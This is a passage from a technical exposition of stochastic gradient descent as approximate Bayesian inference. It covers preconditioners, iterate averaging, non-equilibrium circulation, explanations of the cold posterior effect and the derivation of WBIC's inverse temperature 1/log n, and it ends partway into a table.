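The mismatch disappears if each direction gets its own learning rate. Mandt and colleagues replace η by a matrix K, called a preconditioner, so that the update is w_{t+1} = w_t − Kĝ_B(w_t). Their best choice, extended to any β, is

K = (2B/(nβ)) C⁻¹.

With the learning-rate matrix K, SGD takes shorter steps in noisier directions. In the small-step Gaussian approximation, its stationary covariance is then (nβH)⁻¹, exactly that of the tempered posterior. This holds even if H and C have different eigenvectors. In the normal model with β = 1, K has learning rates of 0.1 for the mean and 0.05 for log s, which reduces SGD's variance for log s from 0.005 to the posterior's 0.0025.

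A full matrix K has d² entries, too many for a large network, so Mandt and colleagues also derive a diagonal version, with entries 2B/(nC_kk) at β = 1. They compared all three variants on linear regressions for wine quality and protein structure, and on a logistic regression that classifies pixels as skin or not. The posterior came from a Gaussian approximation, as did the fit to SGD's iterates. The KL divergences were:

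| Dataset | Single learning rate | Diagonal K | Full K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 11 features | 18.7 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Protein, 8 features | 1,000.9 | 678.4 | 1.8 |
| Skin, 3 features | 0.471 | 0.921 | 0.005 |

The first column already uses the best single learning rate, so tuning η further could not close the gap. The diagonal version removes only a quarter to a third of the divergence on the wine and protein data, which suggests that correlations between the parameters' gradients matter a great deal. On the skin data, it does worse than a single rate. The best diagonal K cannot be worse than the best single rate on the divergence that the theory minimises, so the skin result must come from something the calculation leaves out.

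Common adaptive optimisers only partly even out the temperature across directions. AdaGrad and similar methods divide each parameter's gradient by roughly the square root of its typical squared size, but matching a posterior requires dividing by the noise variance itself. If K is a constant multiple of C^(−1/2) and the eigenvectors coincide, the temperature in direction i is proportional to √c_i, so a hundredfold spread in temperature shrinks to tenfold.

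Averaging SGD's iterates is another way to recover the posterior's shape. Mandt and colleagues show that, for large k, the average of k successive iterates has covariance of about H⁻¹CH⁻¹/(kB), which does not depend on the learning rate. When C = H, this is H⁻¹/(kB), the covariance of a tempered posterior with β = kB/n. Since kB/n is the number of passes through the data that the average covers, averaging over one pass gives β = 1, the ordinary Bayesian posterior. In a linear regression with 10,000 artificial data points drawn from the model itself, the averaged iterates closely reproduced the posterior covariance.

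However, each average must cover enough steps for the effect of SGD's starting point to fade in every direction. In the normal model, one pass is only 20 steps, and the formula of Mandt and colleagues gives the averages about 57% of the posterior variance for the mean and 75% for log s. And if C differs from H, the averages have the "sandwich" covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n, which generally isn't the covariance of a tempered posterior.

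### A mixture model near a singularity

Every calculation so far assumes a quadratic minimum. The same web notes describe a test of SGD where this assumption fails, on a mixture that draws from N(0, 1) with probability 1 − a and from N(b, 1) with probability a. The 200 data points come from this mixture with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and SGD again uses B = 10 and η = 0.1. The model is singular because b has no effect when a = 0 and a has no effect when b = 0. For small b, the data mostly constrain the mixture's mean, ab, so the posterior stretches along a ridge where ab is nearly constant.

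| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the loss, as reported | 0.485 | 0.144 |
| Average position of SGD | 0.308 | 0.200 |
| Posterior mean | 0.342 | 0.238 |

The Gaussian theory centres the distribution of SGD's iterates on the minimum, but the iterates were far from the minimum computed in the notes. Part of the gap may be due to error in that computed minimum. It came from 100,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, which may have been too few on such a flat ridge.

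SGD's cloud also has the wrong shape. If C = H held throughout, the cloud would be round, with variance η/(2B) = 0.005, but its measured variance is 0.0045 along the long axis and 0.0005 along the short axis. The long axis lies at 57° to the a-axis, perpendicular to the ridge through SGD's average position, which runs at −33°. The cloud is therefore longest across the ridge, the direction in which the posterior is narrow.

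The calculation in the notes omits the factor η, which is why the theory's predicted variances seem ten times too large. Including η = 0.1 reduces the predicted variances at the minimum from 0.004 and 0.052 to 0.0004 and 0.0052, about the size of the observed cloud. The predicted axes are also doubtful because the code treats H⁻¹C as symmetric, which is true only if H and C share eigenvectors.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) gives a more likely explanation for the shift. It studies losses that stay the same when one parameter grows and another shrinks to compensate, and shows that minibatch noise pushes SGD towards a balance between the two. If a loss depends only on ab, the gradients for a and b are bg and ag for a common factor g, and each step with learning rate η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g². Minibatch noise keeps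 g away from zero, so a and b drift towards equal size even though the loss doesn't change when ab stays fixed.

The mixture has this symmetry only approximately, but SGD moved in the predicted direction. The value of a² − b² is 0.21 at the reported minimum and 0.05 at SGD's average position. A tempered posterior has no counterpart to this drift, and changing β would not reproduce it.

### Circulating currents

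When C and H have different eigenvectors, the parameters can also circulate. In the isotropic case, the downhill flow of probability and the diffusion flow cancel at every point. With a constant but unequal C, they cancel only if

∇log π = −(2B/η) C⁻¹∇L_n.

The right side must then be the gradient of some function. For a quadratic loss it is −(2B/η)C⁻¹Hu, which is a gradient only if C⁻¹H is symmetric, and that requires C and H to share eigenvectors. If they don't, no density makes the flows cancel. A stationary density still exists, but probability keeps circulating within it without changing its shape.

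Suppose two parameters have curvatures 1 and 3, and their gradient noise has variance 1 in each and a correlation of ½. The noise tends to push both parameters in the same direction, along the diagonal. The steeper parameter then returns towards the minimum three times as fast, so the path back bends towards the shallower parameter's axis. If the shallower parameter is plotted horizontally, the motion is clockwise on average, whether the noise pushes the parameters up or down. The Lyapunov equation gives the parameters a correlation of 0.43 in SGD's stationary distribution, whereas they are uncorrelated in the tempered posterior at every β.

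Such a process violates detailed balance, the condition that every movement is as frequent as its reverse. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that the currents can persist after the training loss has levelled off, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds degenerate losses as another possible cause. A steady loss curve is therefore not evidence that SGD has reached the kind of equilibrium a temperature describes.

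In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) build a general theory on this observation. They write SGD's stationary density as exp(−Φ/T) with T = η/(2B), which defines a potential Φ. SGD then performs a kind of approximate Bayesian inference with a uniform prior and with Φ in place of the training loss. They prove that Φ matches the training loss, up to a constant factor, only when the noise is isotropic. In the normal model, the training loss near its minimum is ½a² + (log s)² plus a constant, while Φ is ½a² + ½(log s)².

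They also attribute the loops to unequal noise alone, which is too strong. In their analysis of the quadratic case, the rotation term vanishes whenever C and H share eigenvectors, however unequal the noise is, although the potential still differs from the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that the eigenvectors are nearly aligned in trained networks, so unequal temperatures may be a larger obstacle to a Bayesian reading than circulation, at least close to a minimum.

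The evidence for unequal noise is strong. In small image classifiers with up to about 27,000 weights, Chaudhari and Soatto found that the rank of C was only 0.3% to 2% of its dimension, and its nonzero eigenvalues varied widely. They also offer weaker evidence for loops, from a tiny network trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs. Its weights' movements had slow periodic components and were correlated over very long lags. But a shallow direction produces long correlations without any circulation, because the effect of a past position along it takes about 1/(ηh) steps to fade. The full gradient was also still shrinking, by about a factor of three over the run, so the network may not have reached a stationary state. The paper also shows SGD circling a saddle point, but in a two-parameter example whose "gradient" is not the gradient of any function, so no loss could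 produce it.

C also changes with w. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that noise proportional to a location-dependent Hessian makes SGD favour flat valleys more than the training loss alone would. C can also shrink as the loss falls, and it vanishes if the model fits every example exactly. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a measured decline in total gradient noise over the training of diffusion models.

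## Cold posteriors and whether SGD behaves like one

Cooling improves the predictions of some Bayesian neural networks, and a single network trained by SGD often predicts better than the ordinary Bayesian posterior. These results do not show that SGD behaves like a cold posterior, because SGD can predict well for other reasons and its temperature depends on a gradient variance that few experiments report.

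### The original experiments

Wenzel and colleagues studied ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and a CNN-LSTM trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They gave every weight a standard normal prior and tempered the prior along with the likelihood (T = 1/β).

Wenzel and colleagues' sampler updates the weights as SGD with momentum does, but adds Gaussian noise scaled to produce the temperature T. The step length shrinks towards zero over a cycle of 50 epochs (passes through the data) and then jumps back up. The sampler saves one network at the end of each cycle, where the simulation is most accurate. A run of 1,500 epochs gave 27 ResNet-20 networks, and the researchers averaged their predicted probabilities.

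At T = 1 this average classified 88.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 92.22% for one network trained by SGD. The average improved clearly once T fell below 0.1, and at T = 0.0001 it still beat both the T = 1 average and SGD. On the film reviews, accuracy at T = 1 was 81.95%, and the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Ng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same type of sampler and nine values of β between 0.1 and 1,000. They ran it with and without data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

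| | SGD | β = 1 | Best β on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 91.9 | 88.4 | 92.8 |
| Without augmentation | 84.9 | 89.1 | 89.9 |

So SGD beats the ordinary posterior only in the augmented runs, and cooling gains 4.4 points there but only 0.8 without augmentation.

Low temperatures were already common when the cold posterior effect got its name. Wenzel and colleagues list earlier samplers that ran at temperatures from 1/5 to below 0.001. One used T = 1/√n because of a programming mistake.

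Their comparison with SGD on CIFAR-10 is flawed because the two methods used different weight penalties. A standard normal prior corresponds to a penalty of 1/(2n), or 0.00001, times the squared weights. The SGD run used a coefficient of 0.002. If the software multiplies this by the squared weights without halving them, it corresponds to a prior variance of 0.005 instead of 1. In other runs, SGD and the sampler used the same penalty, and SGD still did better on large training sets. The cold posterior effect doesn't depend on this comparison, since it concerns the same sampler at different temperatures.

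### Errors in the sampler

A bad sampler could make T = 1 look worse than it is. Wenzel and colleagues checked theirs by using its velocities and positions to compute the temperature it actually reached. For ResNet-20 at T = 1, 98.9% of the velocity-based temperature estimates fell inside a range that should contain 99% of them.

They also generated 100 artificial examples from a small network drawn from the prior, a case in which T = 1 must be optimal on average. Their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method with built-in error correction, both predicted best at T = 1. This test used networks with only ten units per layer, so it is weaker evidence about ResNet-20 than the temperature readings are. On CIFAR-10, extrapolating to an average over infinitely many networks lowered the test cross-entropy at T = 1 from 0.358 to 0.341, which was still worse than at low temperatures.

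Approximation error matters more for mean-field variational inference, which needs less compute and approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each parameter. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show that this error can cause a cold posterior effect in linear regression even when the prior and likelihood are both correct.

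Suppose two inputs are always equal, so that predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. The data then determine the sum precisely and the difference hardly at all. An approximation that uses independent Gaussians cannot represent this. When the prior is weak, it gives the sum twice its correct variance, and setting T = 1/2 corrects the predictions. With P identical inputs, the variance is P times too large and the correction is T = 1/P. For test inputs unlike the training data, the variance can instead be too small, and Odgers and colleagues find that a temperature above 1 helps there.

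One temperature may not be enough to correct such an approximation. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, analyse linear networks with one hidden layer of M units and temper only the likelihood. T must shrink like 1/√M to recover the mean of the exact posterior's predictions, but like 1/M to recover their variance. Apart from constants, these temperatures differ by a factor of 100 at M = 10,000. Neither result explains what Wenzel and colleagues found, because they sampled the posterior instead of fitting Gaussians to it.

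### When cooling improves predictions

Singular learning theory gives the effect of temperature on predictions when n is large. Measure the loss on new data from the loss of the best parameter setting in the model. For predictions averaged over the tempered posterior, the expected excess is then, to leading order,

((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n.

Ng and colleagues take this formula from Watanabe. It covers regular and singular models, including models that cannot reproduce the true distribution. λ is the learning coefficient, and ν is the singular fluctuation, which measures how much predictions for individual examples vary across posterior draws. ν equals β/2 times the expected sum, over the n training examples, of the posterior variance of log p(x_i|w).

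A single draw from the posterior does worse than the average. The logarithm of an average probability exceeds the average logarithm by about half the variance of the logarithm. By the definition of ν, this gap is ν/(nβ) per example. Adding it back gives the expected excess for one draw:

(λ/β + ν)/n.

In a regular model both coefficients are easy to compute. Near the minimum the tempered posterior is Gaussian with covariance (nβH)⁻¹, and the log-probability of example i changes with w at a rate given by its gradient g_i. Its variance is therefore g_iᵀH⁻¹g_i/(nβ), and the n variances add up to tr(CH⁻¹)/β. Hence ν = tr(CH⁻¹)/2, while λ = d/2, and the excess for the average becomes

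[(d − tr(CH⁻¹))/β + tr(CH⁻¹)]/(2n).

Raising β shrinks only the term (d − tr(CH⁻¹))/β, so cooling helps the average only if tr(CH⁻¹) is below d. If the model is correctly specified, C = H and the trace equals d, so temperature makes no difference at this order. Ng and colleagues point to a 2024 analysis by McLatchie and colleagues that used a different method and also found little effect of temperature in large samples.

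The two-parameter normal model, with H = diag(1, 2), shows all the possibilities because its gradient noise for log s depends on the shape of the data. The table gives the excess loss multiplied by n.

| Data | tr(CH⁻¹) | Average, β = 1 | Average, β = 10 | One draw, β = 1 | One draw, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Laplace | 3.5 | 1 | 1.68 | 2.75 | 1.85 |
| Uniform | 1.4 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

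Cooling improves the average only for uniform data and worsens it for the heavy-tailed Laplace data, but it improves a single draw in every row of the table.

Ng and colleagues note that for neural networks λ and ν are generally unknown, as is how ν changes with β. Differentiating the averaged formula gives −(λ − ν)/β² + ν′(β)(1 − 1/β), where ν′ is the derivative of ν. At β = 1 the ν′ term vanishes and the slope is ν − λ. So slight cooling improves the average, at leading order, exactly when ν is below λ at the ordinary posterior.

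A single draw can improve with cooling even without that condition, because λ/β always falls as β rises. It does improve unless ν grows fast enough to cancel the gain. SGD normally produces one network, which is like a single draw. It can therefore beat a typical draw from the ordinary posterior just by being colder, even for a model with no cold posterior effect.

An experiment by Wenzel and colleagues fits this. They trained ResNet-20 by SGD, switched to the sampler for 500 epochs, then switched back, recording the current network's accuracy throughout. After the switch back to SGD, accuracy returned to the level of ordinary SGD. They were testing whether sampling destroys a useful bias that SGD inherits from its starting point, and concluded that it does not.

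### Curated labels

Suppose a regression model assumes errors of variance s², but their actual variance is v. Then C = (v/s²)H, and tr(CH⁻¹) = dv/s². When the data are less noisy than the model assumes, the trace is below d and cooling helps the average.

Laurence Aitchison argued in 2021 that benchmark datasets are in this situation because their makers curate the labels. Suppose three people label each image independently, and the makers keep an image only if all three agree. If the model gives a class probability p for one labeller, the probability that all three choose it is p³. The log-likelihood is then three times as large, which amounts to β = 3. An ordinary Bayesian posterior for the curated data, with the curation included in the model, would look like a posterior with its likelihood tempered at T = 1/3.

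Curation also gives a meaning to a construction that Wenzel and colleagues rejected. They showed that raising the class probabilities to a power does not by itself give a proper likelihood, because the results no longer add up to 1. With two classes at 0.9 and 0.1, the cubes are 0.729 and 0.001, which leaves 0.27 unassigned. Assigning the remainder to an extra outcome restores a proper likelihood, but they thought it un-Bayesian to give probability to an event that cannot happen. Under curation, the extra outcome occurs when the labellers disagree and the image is thrown away.

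However, *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. The remedy is also hard to apply to CIFAR-10, because the discarded images are missing from the dataset and it is uncertain how many labellers β should represent.

### Data augmentation

Augmentation makes the effect larger, as the 4.4-point and 0.8-point gains above suggest. Ng and colleagues also found that the best β rises gradually as the augmentation gets stronger.

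One possible reason is that when training picks one of an image's K altered versions at random each time, the image's log-likelihood is on average the mean over the K versions, so each version's likelihood is raised to the power 1/K. Someone who treated the versions as K independent examples would want β = K instead. One earlier sampler used T = 1/5 for roughly this reason. But flipped copies of one photograph are far from independent, and Wenzel and colleagues argue from their analysis of augmented likelihoods that n should not be increased to account for them.

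The evidence does not show that data augmentation fully explains the cold posterior effect. Ng and colleagues found a small effect on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, though they report that Izmailov and colleagues found none. They also report that the effect persisted when Nabarro and colleagues accounted for the dependence between augmented copies, and that Kapoor and colleagues could not remove it completely by correcting for the number of augmentations.

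Wenzel and colleagues ran ResNet-20 without augmentation or batch normalisation, a technique that makes each prediction depend on the other examples in the batch. Accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.0193 and 87.1% at T = 1. The test cross-entropies were practically equal, at 0.393 and 0.392, so the effect had disappeared by the measure that the formulas above describe. The film-review network used neither technique and still showed a clear effect, which must have another cause there.

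In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci and colleagues produced a cold posterior effect using curation, augmentation or the prior alone. Finding the effect in a new network therefore does not reveal its cause, and removing one cause may not eliminate the effect.

### Priors and underfitting

A standard normal prior on a network's weights implies a strange prior over its predictions. When Wenzel and colleagues sampled ResNet-20 networks from this prior, each one put most of the CIFAR-10 images into just a few classes. None of the prior variances they tried removed the cold posterior effect.

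Changing the prior's shape has had more success. According to Ng and colleagues, a large experiment by Fortuin and colleagues found that T = 1 gives the best accuracy and test likelihood under heavy-tailed priors, which allow a few weights to be very large. Those posteriors still tended to predict worse than cold posteriors with a Gaussian prior. So a heavy-tailed prior may remove the cold posterior effect by making cold posteriors predict worse, rather than by making T = 1 predict as well as cold posteriors do with a Gaussian prior.

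*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) also proposes heavy-tailed priors as an alternative to the Gaussian priors behind the cold posterior effect. Its priors divide a fixed amount of variance among the weights entering each unit.

van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found a cold posterior effect in deep Q-learning, where a network learns the long-run value of actions in a game. They tried five temperatures from 0 to 1 in a set of small arcade games, with 50 runs each, and lower temperatures went with higher scores. This held even in the game on which they had tuned the sampler at T = 1. They used no augmentation, and the learning targets came from rewards and the network's own predictions instead of human labels, so neither explanation applies. Trained weights followed a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution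 more closely than a normal one, and Laplace priors improved the scores. Statistical tests also rejected the Gaussian likelihood in many of the tasks. But temperature affects how the agent explores and thus which data it collects, so a higher score is not purely a matter of better predictions.

These causes can all be described in terms of underfitting. Yijie Zhang, Yi-Shan Wu, Luis Ortega and Andrés Masegosa, in work reprinted in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), prove that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits. When only the likelihood is tempered, the posterior average of nL_n falls as β rises, at a rate equal to the posterior variance of nL_n. Cooling therefore always fits the training data more closely, which can improve predictions only if the ordinary posterior fit the data too loosely.

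A rough calculation shows how a large network could underfit at T = 1. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters. If they all behaved as in a regular model, a draw from the ordinary posterior would have an average training loss d/(2n) = 2.7 above the minimum. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The actual posterior does far better, so λ must be well below d/2, but the tendency to underfit grows with the size of the network. In line with this, Wenzel and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks had lower best temperatures.

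### Disagreement in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now disagree more about which of these causes to fix than about whether they exist. Odgers and colleagues accept augmentation, likelihoods and priors as explanations, and add approximation error. van der Vaart and colleagues want better priors and likelihoods. Ng and colleagues consider such fixes unnecessary because a tempered posterior is already a valid update rule in generalised Bayesian inference, which does not require the likelihood to be true.

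They also attribute part of the disagreement to different aims. Statisticians working with misspecified models often recommend temperatures above 1 so that the posterior will concentrate on the best parameter or give accurate error bars for it. Deep learning researchers judge the posterior by its averaged predictions. Even within deep learning, the best temperature can depend on the measure used. Fortuin and colleagues found that warmer posteriors tended to have better-calibrated probabilities.

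### Estimating a temperature from the data

If β makes up for a wrong assumption about noise, one can estimate it as a parameter. Ng and colleagues raise the model's probabilities to the power β, rescale them to sum to 1, and use SGD to maximise the resulting likelihood over the weights and β together. They stop when the likelihood on held-out data no longer improves, then run the sampler once at the estimated β.

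In a regression with assumed error variance s², the rescaled model is a Gaussian with variance s²/β. The likelihood is highest when s²/β equals the actual residual variance v, so the estimate is β = s²/v. In the linear case above, the estimate is d/tr(CH⁻¹), which exceeds 1 exactly when cooling helps the average.

On CIFAR-10 the method matched the accuracy of the full grid (92.8% with augmentation, 89.9% without) and ran about eight times faster. Results on three small regression datasets were less consistent. On the one for concrete strength, β = 1 gave the lowest average error, slightly better than the estimated β. Ng and colleagues prove a supporting result only for Gaussian linear regression, and only for averages of the rescaled model, not the original one.

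SGD finds this β by maximizing a likelihood that does not depend on the learning rate or batch size, although both affect how quickly and accurately SGD reaches the maximum. The temperature of SGD's own fluctuations does depend on both, so this β is not SGD's temperature.

### SGD as the case T = 0

In sampling software, the sampler often becomes SGD when the temperature T is set to zero. Wenzel and colleagues prove that their sampler's update is identical to SGD with momentum when the added noise is zero, the step length is constant and all parameters are scaled alike. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, build the same connection into a software library, where the temperature is the loss-scale τ and setting it to zero gives a variant of SGD.

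A posterior at T = 0, however, has all its probability on the best-fitting parameters, while SGD with a constant learning rate keeps moving. The descriptions conflict because T in the software measures only the noise that the sampler adds. Duffield and colleagues take a theoretical limit in which the process runs in continuous time and follows the exact gradient, with no minibatch noise.

Putting both kinds of noise on one scale removes the conflict. In each step, the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues adds noise of variance 2(1 − μ)ηT/n to every parameter's velocity, where μ is the momentum. The minibatch contributes η²σ²/B. For isotropic gradient noise and small steps, the total is the noise of a sampler with exact gradients at the temperature

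T + nησ²/(2B(1 − μ)).

At T = 0 only the second term is left, and it is the isotropic temperature of SGD with momentum, measured relative to Bayes. So SGD has zero temperature as the software defines it, but a positive temperature under the η/B formula.

The settings used by Wenzel and colleagues give the following minibatch temperatures:

| Run | Minibatch temperature | σ² at which it equals 1 |
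|---|---|---|
| Sampler, ResNet-20, start of a cycle | 977σ² | 0.0010 |
| SGD, ResNet-20, first 80 epochs | 195σ² | 0.0051 |
| SGD, ResNet-20, last 20 epochs | 0.098σ² | 10 |
| SGD, film reviews | 1,560σ² | 0.00064 |

SGD had no single temperature during the CIFAR-10 run, because the learning rate fell by a factor of 2,000. If σ² stayed the same, the temperature fell by the same factor. The final network is then a sample from a process that cooled during training, and directions in which the weights adjust slowly may have kept the spread of an earlier, hotter stage.

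At T = 0.0001, minibatch noise exceeds the added noise at the start of each cycle whenever σ² is above about 0.0000001. The sampler is then practically SGD with a cyclical learning rate, and its 27 networks are snapshots of that process. So a close resemblance between SGD and a very cold "posterior" would be partly built into the algorithm.

Averaging the snapshots can still beat a single network. For averaging within one basin, the formulas give a gain of ν/(nβ), which is small at such a low temperature unless ν is very large. The gain more likely comes from the long steps at the start of each cycle, which carry the sampler to different basins, so the saved networks make different mistakes.

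### Is SGD colder than Bayes?

Wenzel and colleagues come close to measuring a temperature for SGD when they check the sampler. One check computes the average of w·∇U(w)/d, which equals T when the sampling is correct. With T set to 1, the average for ResNet-20 was 1.02 when the step length fell to zero in each cycle and 1.7 (standard error 0.18) when the step length was constant. Neither run adjusted the noise separately for each layer.

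If minibatch noise caused the whole excess of 0.7, σ² would be about 0.0007 at the sampler's settings. The SGD run used less momentum, 0.9 instead of 0.98, so its minibatch temperature in the first 80 epochs would be a fifth of 0.7, or about 0.14. SGD would have been about seven times colder than the Bayes posterior from the start, and much colder by the end.

This estimate is fragile. The constant step length causes part of the excess. The gradient variance among samples at T = 1 may also differ from the variance near SGD's solutions, where the training loss is probably lower. The temperature was also uneven. With a constant step length, 51 of the 132 velocity-based readings, taken separately for each group of weights, were too high.

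The overall reading can also look right when the sampling has failed. For the film-review network without layer-by-layer adjustment, it was 1.012, yet the network classified only 51.3% of the reviews correctly, which is about chance level. The reading probably looked right because the data barely constrain most of the network's weights. Such weights follow the prior and contribute the correct value whatever happens to the rest.

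In a separate experiment, Wenzel and colleagues ran the ResNet-20 sampler with batch sizes of 32, 64, 128 and 256. A temperature below 1 was best for all of them, so minibatch noise does not explain the poor result at T = 1. The smallest batch had the lowest test cross-entropy, although by the formula it has eight times the minibatch heat of the largest. If this heat acted just like a higher T, it should hurt whenever T is already above its best value. But smaller batches also mean more steps per epoch, which may have improved the sampling.

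Wenzel and colleagues describe minibatch noise as an additional source of heat. They suggest that its unequal strength in different directions might help generalisation, but they don't develop the idea. To test whether SGD behaves like the best cold posterior, an experimenter would have to measure the gradient variance during constant-rate SGD, convert it to a temperature, and compare that with the best T of a sampler for the same network, weight penalty and augmentation. The experimenter would also have to average predictions over many SGD iterates, because the best T for an average may differ from the best T for a single draw.

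## Why WBIC uses an inverse temperature of 1/log n

Unlike cold posteriors, WBIC uses a posterior hotter than ordinary Bayes. Its setting of β = 1/log n makes the posterior about eleven times hotter for 50,000 examples. Watanabe chose this value because it lets a single posterior average approximate the Bayes free energy, not because it predicts well. Computing the free energy otherwise requires posterior averages at every β between 0 and 1.

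### The free energy

The free energy of a model is

F = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The integral is the probability density of the whole dataset under the model and its prior. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood, or evidence, and use it to compare models. If one model's free energy is 3 lower than another's, the data are about 20 (e³) times as probable under the first model.

For large n, earlier work by Watanabe gives the expansion

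F = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n.

Here w_0 is a parameter that minimises the expected loss, and R_n is a random term whose size does not grow with n. The multiplicity m is 1 plus the exponent of log(1/ε) in the volume V(ε) of low-loss parameters.

The term λ log n comes from that volume. The likelihood exp(−nL_n) is close to its peak only where the average loss is within about 1/n of its minimum. By the definition of λ, this region has a volume of roughly n^(−λ), so the integral is roughly exp(−nL_n(w_0)) · n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is therefore roughly nL_n(w_0) + λ log n. In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the older Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In a singular model λ is usually unknown, because it depends on the true distribution. WBIC estimates the sum of the two terms without a value for λ.

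### One average in place of an integral

Let F(β) be the free energy with the likelihood raised to the power β:

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

F(0) is zero because the prior integrates to 1, and F(1) is the free energy itself. Differentiating with respect to β gives the average of nL_n over the tempered posterior. If A(β) denotes this average, then

F = ∫₀¹ A(β) dβ.

Physicists call this method thermodynamic integration. Unless the loss is constant, A falls as β rises, at a rate equal to Var_β(nL_n), the variance of nL_n over the tempered posterior. The integral of A over an interval of length 1 is also its mean height there, and a continuous falling curve passes through its mean height exactly once. There is therefore exactly one β* between 0 and 1 with

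A(β*) = F.

This is the third theorem in Watanabe's paper. It holds for every n, not just for large datasets.

Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, describe β* geometrically as the inverse temperature at which the tempered posterior is equally far, in KL divergence, from the prior and the ordinary posterior. This holds because the logarithm of the posterior density divided by the prior density is F − nL_n(w), and its average over the tempered posterior is the difference between the two divergences. This average is zero exactly when A(β) = F.

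If β* were known, one sampling run at that temperature would be enough. Friel and colleagues approximated the integral for a mixture model using a grid of 40 temperatures, each of which needs its own run. But β* depends on the data, the model and the prior, and solving for it directly requires F, the quantity we want to find. WBIC replaces β* with a value that depends only on n.

### The λ/β law

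That value follows from how A(β) depends on β. Take a model with one parameter, an excess loss of exactly w^(2k) and a flat prior on the whole line. Measured from the minimum, the tempered posterior has the normalising integral

Z(β) = ∫ exp(−nβw^(2k)) dw.

Substituting w = (nβ)^(−1/(2k)) u removes nβ from the exponent:

Z(β) = (nβ)^(−1/(2k)) ∫ exp(−u^(2k)) du.

The remaining integral is a constant. The exponent 1/(2k) is the learning coefficient λ of this loss: 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, as before. So log Z(β) = −λ log β plus terms that do not involve β. The average of nw^(2k) is the negative derivative of log Z, which is

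λ/β.

This result is exact, and it is the earlier rule that the average excess loss equals λτ, multiplied by n.

For more complicated losses, Watanabe uses Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry. It gives coordinates in which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers, and the coordinate with the smallest exponent determines λ. In one of the paper's examples, a small neural network with parameters a, b and c has excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Its λ is 3/4, half the 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters. In general, Z(β) is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ), apart from logarithmic factors, so the leading term of the excess is again λ/β.

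The free energy contains λ log n where A(β) contains λ/β. They are equal when

β = 1/log n.

λ cancels, which is why WBIC can use the same temperature for every model.

In the integral, the excess loss λ/β contributes λ log n between β = 1/n and β = 1, and each tenfold range of β contributes the same amount, λ log 10. Below about 1/n, the data hardly constrain the parameters, so the prior limits the loss and the excess no longer follows λ/β. Over the range where it does, the mean of 1/β is about log n, so the excess loss at β = 1/log n is about equal to the mean excess over the whole integral.

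### The theorem for other constants

Watanabe's main theorem covers β = β_0/log n for any positive constant β_0:

A(β) = nL_n(w_0) + (λ log n)/β_0 + U_n √(λ log n/(2β_0)) + O(1).

U_n is a random variable with mean zero that becomes Gaussian as n grows, and O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded. The first two terms match those of the free energy when β_0 = 1, but at β_0 = 3 the average contains only a third of the complexity penalty.

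The choice of β_0 can change which model WBIC selects. In *Learning under Singularity*, Liu and Suzuki (2024) generated 200 points from each of two normal distributions and fitted mixtures with one to four components. With β_0 = 1, the criterion was lowest for two components, the correct number, but with β_0 = 10 it was lowest for three. For data from three distributions, the criterion selected three components with β_0 = 1 and four with β_0 = 10. At these sample sizes, β_0 = 10 puts β above 1, so the posterior is colder than the Bayesian posterior and the penalty is too weak.

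One of the theorem's conditions bounds the average squared difference in log-likelihood between w_0 and a nearby parameter by a multiple of the average difference. This condition holds if the model is regular or can reproduce the true distribution. Watanabe notes that it can fail for a singular model that cannot reproduce the true distribution. A neural network trained on photographs is plausibly such a model.

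### Why finite samples can need another value

Equating A(β) with the free energy more carefully gives the random correction

β* = (1/log n) · (1 + U_n/√(2λ log n) + smaller terms).

If the model can reproduce the true distribution, U_n has variance below 1. For n = 50,000, the correction then has a standard deviation of at most 25% of λ log n when λ = 3/4, and at most about 2% when λ = 100. U_n is exactly zero in every regular model and in some singular ones.

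The prior can move β* much further. Suppose n observations come from a normal distribution with variance 1, the unknown mean has a normal prior with variance v, and the sample mean happens to equal the prior mean. The formulas that Friel and colleagues give for this model then simplify to

β* = 1/log(1 + nv) − 1/(nv).

At n = 50 WBIC always uses β = 0.256, but the correct value depends on v:

| Prior variance v | β* | Free energy above nL_n at the best fit | WBIC above nL_n at the best fit |
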